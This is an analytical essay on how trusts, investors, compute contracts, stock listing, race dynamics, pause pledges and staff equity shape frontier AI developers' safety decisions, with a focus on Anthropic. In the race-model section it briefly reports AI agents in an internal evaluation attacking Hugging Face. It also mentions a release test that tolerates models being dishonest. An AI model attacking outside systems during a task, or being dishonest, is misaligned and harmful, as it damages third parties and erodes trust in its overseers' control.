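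Trustees need to hear when something is wrong, even if they don't understand every test result. They have a right to advance notice of some board actions, and they advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks. The 2024 version of the company's safety framework also had executives show the trust their report on a model's dangerous capabilities before releasing the model. In each case the information comes from the managers whose conduct it concerns. Anthropic has not published any rule that would let trustees question staff in private or hire their own experts, though the unpublished trust agreement may contain one.

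No public account shows the trust removing a director or electing one against management's wishes. Its known uses of power are appointments that Anthropic welcomed. When Hastings joined, for example, Daniela Amodei called him "an ideal addition to our board". The trustees may still get their way in private, because they can replace most of the board, but outsiders couldn't tell such influence from agreement.

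### How much the structure protects

Anthropic has arguably protected its mission from investors better than any other frontier developer. Google, Meta and SpaceX have no body charged with protecting a mission. OpenAI has one, but it shares most of its directors with the company, whereas Anthropic's known trustees and directors are different people. Anthropic's largest suppliers cannot vote their stock, and public shareholders cannot win a vote unless the founders are divided. The founders would have to agree unanimously to drop the mission, and would probably need their employees' support too.

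OpenAI's foundation has clearer power than Anthropic's trust to stop a particular model, because its safety committee can order a halt to a release. Anthropic's trustees would have to change the board first, and Frazier saw no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring that decisions on risky releases go to the board. On safety questions, OpenAI's directors must put the mission first, while Anthropic's directors must balance it against profit, as they do on every other question.

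Those who think the founders hold the real control can cite evidence from almost every stage of the process. The founders run the company and give the trustees much of their information. They helped choose the first trustees, they decide who fills the three other board seats, and one of them sits on the committee whose consent the trust may need. According to UA.News, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that the founders' interests and the trust's interests may each differ from those of other shareholders. Each founder's stake is now worth more than $20 billion.

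This second case is stronger as long as the founders agree with each other. The trust can cause serious difficulty for seven united founders and could win if they split, but it probably could not hold out against all of them and their staff. The founders may well use their control cautiously. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking abilities, which surely cost it some revenue. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped to delay the model, at a time when "they felt they were leading the pack".

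## Investors, computing contracts and the stock market

Investors who cannot vote, such as Amazon and Google at Anthropic, can still influence a developer through the terms on which they supply money and computing power. A stock-market listing brings in other investors, who have little power at shareholder meetings but set the share price every day through their trading.

### Money that depends on a decision

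In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who valued it at $157 billion. *The New York Times* reported that the investment would become debt if OpenAI did not turn itself into a for-profit company within two years. The investors could then demand repayment as lenders, instead of complaining or selling their shares as dissatisfied shareholders can. OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024, so it would probably have spent the money long before the deadline.

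The nonprofit's directors could still keep the old structure, but they would then have had to find $6.6 billion to repay investors. This threat weakened as OpenAI raised more money, which it could use for the repayment. However, the new money came with a similar condition. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, led a round of up to $40 billion in March 2025, and disclosed that the sum could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

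The investors got part of what they wanted. The restructuring of October 2025 replaced their capped-return claims with ordinary stock, and SoftBank paid the rest of its investment that December. But OpenAI had already dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, and the investors stayed anyway, apparently because they cared more about the cap on their returns than about who appointed the directors. The deadline may even have helped the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could ask for more because a long dispute would have cost OpenAI so much.

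Some later deals reward growth. In September 2025 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, said that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in instalments as OpenAI brought each gigawatt of computing capacity into use. It instead invested $30 billion in early 2026. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest $15 billion in OpenAI and another $35 billion once OpenAI met certain conditions. According to press reports, a stock-market listing would satisfy those conditions. Such terms give a developer a reason to build computing capacity or list its shares sooner, though OpenAI still postponed its listing.

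### What a three-month delay would cost

Developers order computing power years before they know how many customers they will have. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes *The Wall Street Journal*'s finding that Anthropic must pay around $450 billion over seven to ten years under cloud computing agreements, most of which it cannot cancel. Spread evenly, that is between $11 billion and $16 billion a quarter.

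The final versions of the prospectus gave a broader total of $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after 30 September 2026, and Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The $451.6 billion is close to the *Journal*'s figure only by coincidence, because it includes much more than cloud agreements. Anthropic also estimated that it might pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

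The table compares these obligations with Anthropic's revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and the $131.8 billion it held in cash and short-term investments on 30 September. Both figures are from The Tech Portal.

| Obligations counted | Average per quarter | Share of third-quarter revenue | Quarters that September's cash would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| $450 billion in cloud agreements, over ten years | $11.3 billion | 66% | 11.7 |
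| The same, over seven years | $16.1 billion | 95% | 8.2 |
| All obligations due in the year to September 2027 | $17.7 billion | 104% | 7.5 |
| All obligations from October 2027 to the end of 2030 | $29.3 billion | 173% | 4.5 |

The cost of delaying a model is the revenue lost by waiting, though these sums are easily mistaken for it. Suppose that over three months Anthropic would earn R₁ with a new model and R₀ without it, and that in either case it owes C for computing and spends X on everything else. It ends the quarter with R₁ − C − X if it releases the model and R₀ − C − X if it waits, so the delay costs it R₁ − R₀.

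Anthropic's revenue rose by about $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If a three-month delay prevented a rise of that size, Anthropic would miss out on $5.4 billion of revenue in the first affected quarter, equal to 4% of the cash it held in September, and a similar sum in each later quarter until it caught up.

Postponing a training run could cost less than that in the short term, because the chips could be put to other uses. Serving customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026, and most of the rest went on training, research and its own use of Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The company also said customers wanted more computing than it had, so it could sell them some of the capacity set aside for training. It could also give some to safety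 researchers.

The computing bill matters much more if growth slows for a long time. In September 2026 Amodei argued that slowing the whole industry to gain "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for two years, and its costs apart from computing stayed near $5 billion a quarter, roughly their second-quarter level, it would fall about $92 billion short on the obligations in the last two rows of the table. It already had more than that in September, before it raised about $119 billion from the listing and a private sale of stock.

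On paper, Anthropic could afford two years without growth. This assumes that revenue would hold steady, which is the assumption most likely to fail. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes the money for computing, but its customers can leave at any time. They would have more reason to leave if rivals kept improving their models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) warns that the company could struggle to meet its commitments if demand for its products is close to its limit.

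Anthropic is already operating close to break-even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links this change to Anthropic's purchases of extra computing capacity at short notice. Construction delays would give the company some financial relief, because it pays the big cloud companies only as they deliver capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

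OpenAI's obligations are harder to measure. In November 2025 Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or roughly $44 billion a quarter. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030, which would average about $30 billion a quarter from the start of 2026. Neither figure shows how much OpenAI would owe if it used less computing, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation for OpenAI with any confidence, though its prospectus should make that possible.

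### Suppliers that own shares and build rival models

Sean reports that Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. Amazon and Google each also held Anthropic stock worth more than $100 billion at the offering price. Both resell Claude to their cloud customers, and Reuters reported that 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came through their platforms. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also develop their own AI models.

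These roles give Amazon conflicting interests. If Anthropic delayed a model, Amazon would still collect its minimum payments for computing, but it might earn less from reselling Claude, and its stake in Anthropic might lose value. Amazon's own models might gain some customers. It is hard to predict which effect would matter most to Amazon, but a supplier that owns stock may not want what an ordinary shareholder wants, because it can profit from a developer's spending even when the developer loses money.

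Contracts can also give such partners rights that their shares do not, including ways to take part in decisions without voting. In January 2025, the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the partnerships gave the cloud companies various rights to be consulted and some control and exclusivity rights, and required the developers to spend much of the money they received on their investors' services.

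The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in November 2024 that Google had not gained "material influence" over Anthropic. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had held such influence over OpenAI since 2019 but did not control it. This distinction between influence and control fits Altman's dismissal, which Microsoft could not reverse but made very hard to sustain.

Anthropic has also agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing capacity through 2029 from Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. Musk therefore earns money from a rival's growth. He could hurt that rival by withholding capacity, though the size of the contract would make that expensive for SpaceX too.

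A developer with several suppliers is harder to pressure. Anthropic can move work among four families of chips, and it plans to lease more data-centre capacity directly to depend less on competitors. However, this plan relies on other large partners. Broadcom, which helps design some of the chips, may provide up to $42 billion of financing, and UA.News also reports $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. At the time of the stock market listing, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and two other chip companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic stock privately. Anthropic will spend some of that money on computing from the same companies.

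No public evidence shows that Amazon, Google or Microsoft has used its position to hurry a particular model or weaken a safety test. Such pressure would be hard to detect, because a supplier can favour a fast-growing customer when allocating scarce chips without mentioning safety, and a developer's managers may anticipate what the supplier wants.

### What a listing adds

A listed company reports its results every quarter, and analysts publish forecasts for it to meet. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* reported that in late November 2026, twelve analysts recommended buying the shares and two recommended holding them, with an average price target of about $150.

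Executives do change their plans to meet such forecasts. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed about 400 American finance executives for a 2005 paper. A majority said they would delay a worthwhile project if starting it meant missing the quarter's earnings target, and 78% would give up some long-term value to make earnings smoother. In a 2015 paper, the economist Shai Bernstein compared companies that went public with companies that applied to but withdrew. He found that the quality of research inside the newly public companies fell and that skilled inventors left. Neither study concerned AI developers, and earnings pressure could affect safety work differently from other research. But a safety test that delays revenue and yields no visible product is the kind of spending that executives under such pressure tend to postpone.

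Anthropic's leaders are unusually protected from this pressure because investors who dislike a falling share price cannot replace the board. But the share price still determines how much stock the company must issue to raise money. To raise $50 billion, Anthropic would have to sell about 600 million shares at $83 but only about 400 million at $123. The share price also affects recruitment and the founders' own wealth.

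Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, which gave them an immediate personal interest in the share price. Most other existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days, and the founders and holders of more than 0.5% of the company must wait up to a year. The offering involved 980 million shares, but The Tech Portal reports that holders could sell about 3.6 billion more before those periods end. The first year of trading will therefore include several dates when many insiders can sell at once and would especially dislike a delay to a model.

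Once a developer lists its shares, investors can sue it for misleading them. These suits are easiest to win when they concern the registration statement, because the Securities Act of 1933 does not require buyers to prove that the company intended to deceive them. For most later statements, they must prove intent or recklessness. If executives called a model's safeguards adequate when internal tests showed otherwise, and the shares fell when the truth came out, investors could sue for their losses. Such a suit would compensate shareholders, not the people the model had harmed, but it might force the company to hand over the tests.

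The same threat encourages companies to make vague promises, since courts rarely penalise general optimism. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's prospectus played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. Moran mentions a different kind of lawsuit, in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. That case does not depend on what the companies told shareholders.

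Anthropic filled in its table of contractual obligations on 2 November, after leaving it blank in its first confidential filing, five confidential amendments and the first public version, according to National Law Review. Anyone can now use the table to estimate how much pressure those contracts create. In October, journalists had to piece together totals from separate deals.

Quarterly reports can also mislead. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but most of that was a non-cash accounting charge. The company had borrowed through notes that convert into stock, and accounting rules treated a rise in the stock's expected value as a loss. Operating results and cash are a better guide to whether the company can afford to delay.

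### How investors have reacted so far

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in its IPO. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day just above $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). *Anthropic Stock Is Now Trading as ANT* (finanzen.at, 2026) reports that they were at about $78 three trading days later. *Prediction* (finanzen.at, 2026) attributes the drop to a general fall in AI stocks, caused partly by worries about spending on computing. In early December the shares reached a record $123.18, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

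During the recovery, Anthropic announced its first safety decision as a listed company. On Monday 30 November, Amodei said that the company had moved pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January to raise its safety and security standards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that he said no incident had prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. The shares rose 15.9%, from $91.88 at the previous trading day's close to $106.45.

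The rise in Anthropic's share price shows that investors did not panic about the delay, but it does not prove that they approved of it. On the same day, investors expected index funds to buy the stock because the index company MSCI was adding it to its global indexes, an analyst published a high estimate of Anthropic's revenue, and AI stocks were recovering generally. Any of these could have offset a fall of several per cent caused by the delay. Researchers would normally estimate how much a share moves with its industry and look for an unusual movement on the day of the news, but Anthropic had only six earlier days of trading on which to base that estimate.

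Even MarketBeat's automated notices differed on the delay. *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* classed it as neutral for the shares because stronger safeguards might increase trust in the company's models, but another notice later that day classed it as negative.

### Does capital always win?

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive "a race to the bottom". A stronger version of this worry is that a developer always needs more money than it earns, so its funders eventually get their way, regardless of its charter. OpenAI's history supports part of this argument. Its investors had no votes, but OpenAI removed the limit on their profits within about a year of the 2024 funding round.

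A developer with plenty of cash can refuse such terms. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had more cash than any company outside banking except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to Understanding AI. An investor who offered another $6.6 billion on condition that it abolish the trust would have very little bargaining power. This protection lasts only as long as the cash, which Anthropic's contracts will use up much faster if revenue disappoints.

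Non-voting shares are a more permanent barrier to investor influence. But Anthropic's founders have votes and own a great deal of stock, so they still have a strong interest in profit even if outside investors have no influence.

The delays are the best evidence against the claim. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release, OpenAI paused training and kept its largest run on hold, and OpenAI's safety committee has twice requested a delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei maintains that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz only partly agrees. He writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice.

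If Amodei is right that no incident prompted the postponement of the pretraining run, it is harder to argue that circumstances forced it. The postponement also went further than Mowshowitz had expected, since he read the prospectus as ruling out any slowdown that rivals did not share. At the average rate for the coming year, about $8 billion of Anthropic's computing obligations would fall due over six weeks, and the company chose to wait anyway. But it had just raised a record sum, and its existing models were still earning money. OpenAI's directors had much less room to refuse in 2024, because a deadline was approaching and they could not cover the company's losses without new investors.

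## Competition between developers

A developer with enough cash to wait must still consider what its rivals would do in the meantime. If each company expects the others to carry on, all of them may take risks that none would take without rivals.

### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry as a simple game. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

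A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that rival, meaning how much it loses when the rival wins instead. Enmity in this sense need not involve dislike. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. It then has two options:

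- Let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower on average.
- Overtake, which is worth slightly less than s − Δ.

The follower stays behind if s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to:

s ≤ Δ / e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity (Δ / e), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

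Both teams would prefer full precautions. The leader would then win safely and get 1 instead of 0.4, and the follower would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But the follower could do better by cutting its safety to just under 0.8 and winning. The leader would then cut its own, and the cuts would continue until the leader's safety fell to 0.4, where the follower no longer gains by undercutting it.

This is the safest outcome that neither team would want to leave. If ties go to the leader, the teams could also settle where the follower takes no precautions and the leader keeps its precautions at 0.2, which gives an 80% chance of disaster.

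### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for any number of teams, with three assumptions about what the teams know. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 72% |
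| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When every team's capability is public, adding teams tends to put the top two closer together, which leaves the leader less room for caution. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

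The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Teams knowing nobody's capability, including their own, is never more dangerous than their knowing only their own or everyone's, because a team that doesn't know how strong it is has no special reason to gamble. Which of the other two cases is more dangerous depends on the model's parameters. Knowing only their own capability is more dangerous in this example, but knowing everyone's is more dangerous at maximum enmity.

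### Where the model and the industry differ

The model has a single race with a single winner, but AI developers release several systems a year and the lead changes hands. A company that falls behind this year can catch up next year, so it has less reason to gamble everything now. Repeated contests also let companies reward or punish each other's conduct.

The model is probably too pessimistic in assuming that safety is purely a cost. Some precautions improve the product, because customers want AI models that do what they ask and nothing else. Courts can also make a careless company pay damages.

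It is too optimistic in assuming that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal evaluation at OpenAI. A company in fifth place could do serious harm in the same way, so more teams would add sources of danger as well as pressure.

Enmity also varies between companies. Amazon and Google own stock in Anthropic, so they would share in its success, whereas Musk has spent years in court against OpenAI. In the model, every team knows exactly how dangerous a given level of safety is, but real executives disagree widely about this. An executive who thinks disaster is nearly impossible may cut precautions even if they feel little enmity toward competitors.

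The numbers therefore can't serve as estimates of real danger. The model is more useful for explaining why a company with a secure lead can be more cautious than one with a rival close behind.

In their 2019 paper *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield identified five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate: trust that others will cooperate, a large gain if everyone cooperates, a small loss for a company that cooperates when others don't, a small gain from not cooperating when others do, and a large loss if nobody cooperates.

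These conditions fit into one inequality. Let p be the chance that the others keep their side of a deal. Let R be what a company gets if everyone is careful, T if it alone cuts corners, S if it alone is careful and P if nobody is. Cooperation pays when:

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P

The follower in the example above would get 0.5 if both teams were fully careful (R), and almost 0.8 if it cut corners while the leader did not (T). It would therefore cheat even if it trusted the leader completely. A contract or a law could remove the temptation by imposing a penalty worth more than 0.3. Companies that own part of each other have less to gain by cheating, and may need only good evidence that the others are keeping to the deal.

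### Pause pledges that depend on rivals

Competition affects the promises developers make in their safety frameworks. Many frameworks contain a pledge to stop training or releasing models if dangerous capabilities arrive before adequate safeguards. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve included conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

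Anthropic's pledge was one of the strictest. Williams and Freund describe it in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as a commitment to pause if the company could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The version in force in 2025 also committed Anthropic to stopping a pretraining run if the model became too capable for the company's existing security.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It admits that this situation had not yet arisen.

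The new policy has two commitments to delay development and release. Both concern "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
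- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

A third commitment requires Anthropic to make a "significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard if doing so would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the rival. It does not necessarily require a delay.

Under the first commitment, the developer acts like the leader in the race model, which takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. The second is an offer to cooperate with rivals that also cooperate, but a single careless competitor is enough to cancel it. Neither applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when developers in the model are least cautious. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it, but this does not commit it to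 pausing.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in *responsible scaling policy v3* by pointing out that earlier versions allowed Anthropic to withdraw important commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A reader on the forum LessWrong replied that the change was massive because the old text read as an unconditional promise. Karnofsky is right that the earlier versions allowed withdrawal, but Anthropic would have had to withdraw openly, after a rival had behaved badly. Under the new policy, it has no obligation to delay unless it has evidence about its rivals.

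The table compares Anthropic's change with the frameworks of three other developers. For those three, the later wording comes from the version in force in December 2025.

| Developer | Earlier pledge | Later wording | What depends on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training until the required security is in place (2025) | Delay highly capable models in two situations (2026) | Both situations: a significant lead, or strong safety measures at every close competitor |
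| OpenAI | Develop a model further only if safeguards bring its risk below "critical" (2023) | Halt development at the critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards (2025) | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Put work on hold, or add other protections, if a model reaches a threshold too soon (2024) | Continue if the company judges the risk acceptable (2025) | Security can count as adequate if it matches that of similar models |
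| Meta | No earlier framework | Stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta cannot reduce the risk (2025) | Implied by "uniquely": a model may not qualify if a rival's already offers the same help |

OpenAI's clause about rivals is narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI can lower its safeguards in response to a rival only if it confirms what the rival has done, judges that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival. However, OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he chooses, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains.

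Google DeepMind's wording is the loosest of the four. It introduces the grounds for continuing with "for example", so the company could find others, and it allows the company to treat the industry's usual level of security as good enough. If several developers reasoned this way, they could all settle at the same low standard.

Standards vary among frontier developers. In 2025 xAI's framework had no conditions for halting development, and one of its release tests required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on the MASK benchmark. If xAI were about to build a highly capable model, Anthropic's second commitment could apply only if Anthropic had strong evidence that xAI's protections were much better than this.

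The law may have affected how companies write these pledges. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets each choose its own thresholds. A company has a reason to promise less if the state can enforce its promises. Developers that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agreed not to proceed with a model unless they find its risks acceptable. The text makes no exception for competition from rivals, though each company assesses its own risks.

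### The calls to slow down together

Anthropic's argument for the new policy also supports a rule that covers all developers. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers asked the US government for help with this in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and Hassabis proposed a standards body to test frontier models. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared August 2026 to a motor race under a yellow flag, when every driver slows down and nobody may overtake, but added that AI developers had no formal agreement of that kind.

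On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace.

They individually committed to much less than they endorsed. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis supported the direction but thought the details still needed work. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Amodei thought that stronger global agreements were unlikely and that democracies could slow down only so far without losing their lead over China. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that rivals have checked each other before, as when the United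 States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors to missile sites from 1987.

The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article.

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November with principles for a federal law. The law would require risk assessments before training, internal use and release, and would let a regulator block dangerous models. A developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve the next one for an initial period of about 60 to 90 days. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese version of an article about the essay, adds that companies would do only safety and security work with a model for the first 14 days after training it. The law could also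 forbid developers to train or deploy models beyond a certain capability without adequate safeguards.

In terms of the race model, a law imposing a waiting period on all developers would slow the leader and the follower equally, so neither would lose its place. A penalty for breaking the law would reduce the gain from cheating. Anthropic seems to be waiting for such a law before it limits its own use of AI to build AI. Mowshowitz notes in thezvi that the company's prospectus treats this use as Anthropic's core business plan and warns that the company will lose to rivals if the plan fails.

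Altman and Brockman replied to Amodei's second essay within hours. They proposed a limit on how much smarter than people an AI may become, which developers could raise in steps as they proved their safeguards. To measure progress, OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and promised to publish its results regularly. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that developers calculate the score differently, which makes comparisons hard. A shared limit would need a common measure. Armstrong and colleagues' results also suggest that publishing capabilities could make the race more dangerous without a binding limit. UA.News points out that OpenAI also left open what role governments should play and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

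Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a first step that one developer could take without waiting for the rest. It would publish who holds each power over its models, and how long it takes to build a system compared with checking one. The developer should lose little if no one follows, which is one of Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's conditions. Publishing this information would not reveal what the models can do or slow anyone down.

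### Who would gain from a slowdown

Some critics think the companies want regulation for commercial reasons. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large developers can absorb fixed compliance costs that small ones cannot. Amodei wants the rules to apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves regulators to decide which companies those are, and whether Sacks is right depends heavily on their decision.

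The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge because, he argues, companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, while the argument over AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, thinks a slower race would help developers in a different way. Each more capable model costs far more than the last, so slowing down would make it easier for investors to see how the companies will become profitable. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes a slowdown, and his company would sell fewer chips if developers trained fewer models.

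Albergotti's point also helps to explain why the companies can't just agree among themselves to slow down. Competition law forbids many agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, and a pact that saved all the developers money could look like a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law that imposed the same delay on everyone would mostly avoid this problem, so executives who appeal to government are not necessarily trying to avoid acting themselves.

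Anthropic acted alone when it postponed its next pretraining run in November. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up some of the lost time. He also promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

The postponement is evidence against the strongest version of the race argument, in which no company waits unless its rivals do. But Anthropic was in a good position to wait. Mowshowitz had judged that its models were clearly the best available, at least until OpenAI's next releases, and OpenAI had held back some of its own training earlier in the year. A company that is more cautious when it is ahead might have made the same choice as one that acts on principle. If a rival overtook Anthropic before January and Anthropic still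 extended the delay, that would be stronger evidence that it was acting on principle.

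## Pay, equity and dissent among staff

Anthropic pays its staff partly in stock, so when it postponed its next pretraining run, it put its employees' money at risk as well as its investors'. Employees are also a check on management, because they often see a problem before the directors do and can refuse to work on something, resign, or go to a regulator. Losing them is expensive, since Anthropic took in more than $6.6 million of revenue per employee in the year to September 2026, according to thezvi. But their stock gives them a financial reason not to object to a lucrative model.

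### Grants, vesting and share sales

Developers give staff two main kinds of equity. An option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed exercise price, so its holder gains when the share price rises above that price. A restricted stock unit turns into a share at no cost once the employee has met certain conditions. Both usually vest over several years, meaning employees earn them a few at a time and forfeit the rest if they leave.

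Suppose an employee has v vested and u unvested options with an exercise price of K, and the share price is P. Then:

paper gain = (v + u)(P − K)

cost of resigning = u(P − K)

The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports that Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September 2026, at an average exercise price of $2.91. About $73 billion of that had vested. If all the holders had left then, they would have lost the other $46 billion, an average of nearly $9 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees. Individual amounts vary enormously because people who joined early got far cheaper options.

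Sacra, a research firm, estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees could have at least $1 million each in vested equity before tax. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, puts 598 employees other than the founders at $100 million or more. Those 598 people together would hold at least $60 billion, equal to half of all the option gains in September, so Hill's figure can be right only if the wealth is very unevenly distributed. Reuters could not verify either estimate.

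Junior staff have benefited as well. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised an administrative job, mostly managing calendars and expenses, at $140,000 to $190,000 a year plus equity. The options it granted that year had an average exercise price of $1.30. At the November offering price of $83, about 12,000 of those options would yield a paper gain of $1 million.

Before a company goes public, employees can't easily sell their vested equity, because there is no public market and the company usually restricts transfers. Developers therefore organise sales themselves. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back shares from people who had worked there for at least two years. Each could sell up to 20% of their holdings, to a maximum of $2 million, at a company valuation of $61.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. OpenAI's current and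 former employees sold $6.6 billion of stock in October 2025. tportal's *AI div spreman za izlazak na burzu?* puts the valuation for that sale at about $500 billion.

Anthropic's next sale, in April 2026, came to $4.66 billion at $25.91 a share, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Someone holding an option with an exercise price of $1.30 gained $24.61 a share by selling then. Seven months later, the same option was worth $81.70 a share at the offering price.

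Investors pay more for a company whose models and revenue are improving quickly, so equity ties an employee's wealth to speed. Someone with 100,000 options exercisable at $1.30 would have had a gain of about $7.7 million when Anthropic's shares fell to $78 in November, and $12.2 million at the December record. If a delay moved the price by a tenth, they would gain or lose around $1 million, several times most salaries.

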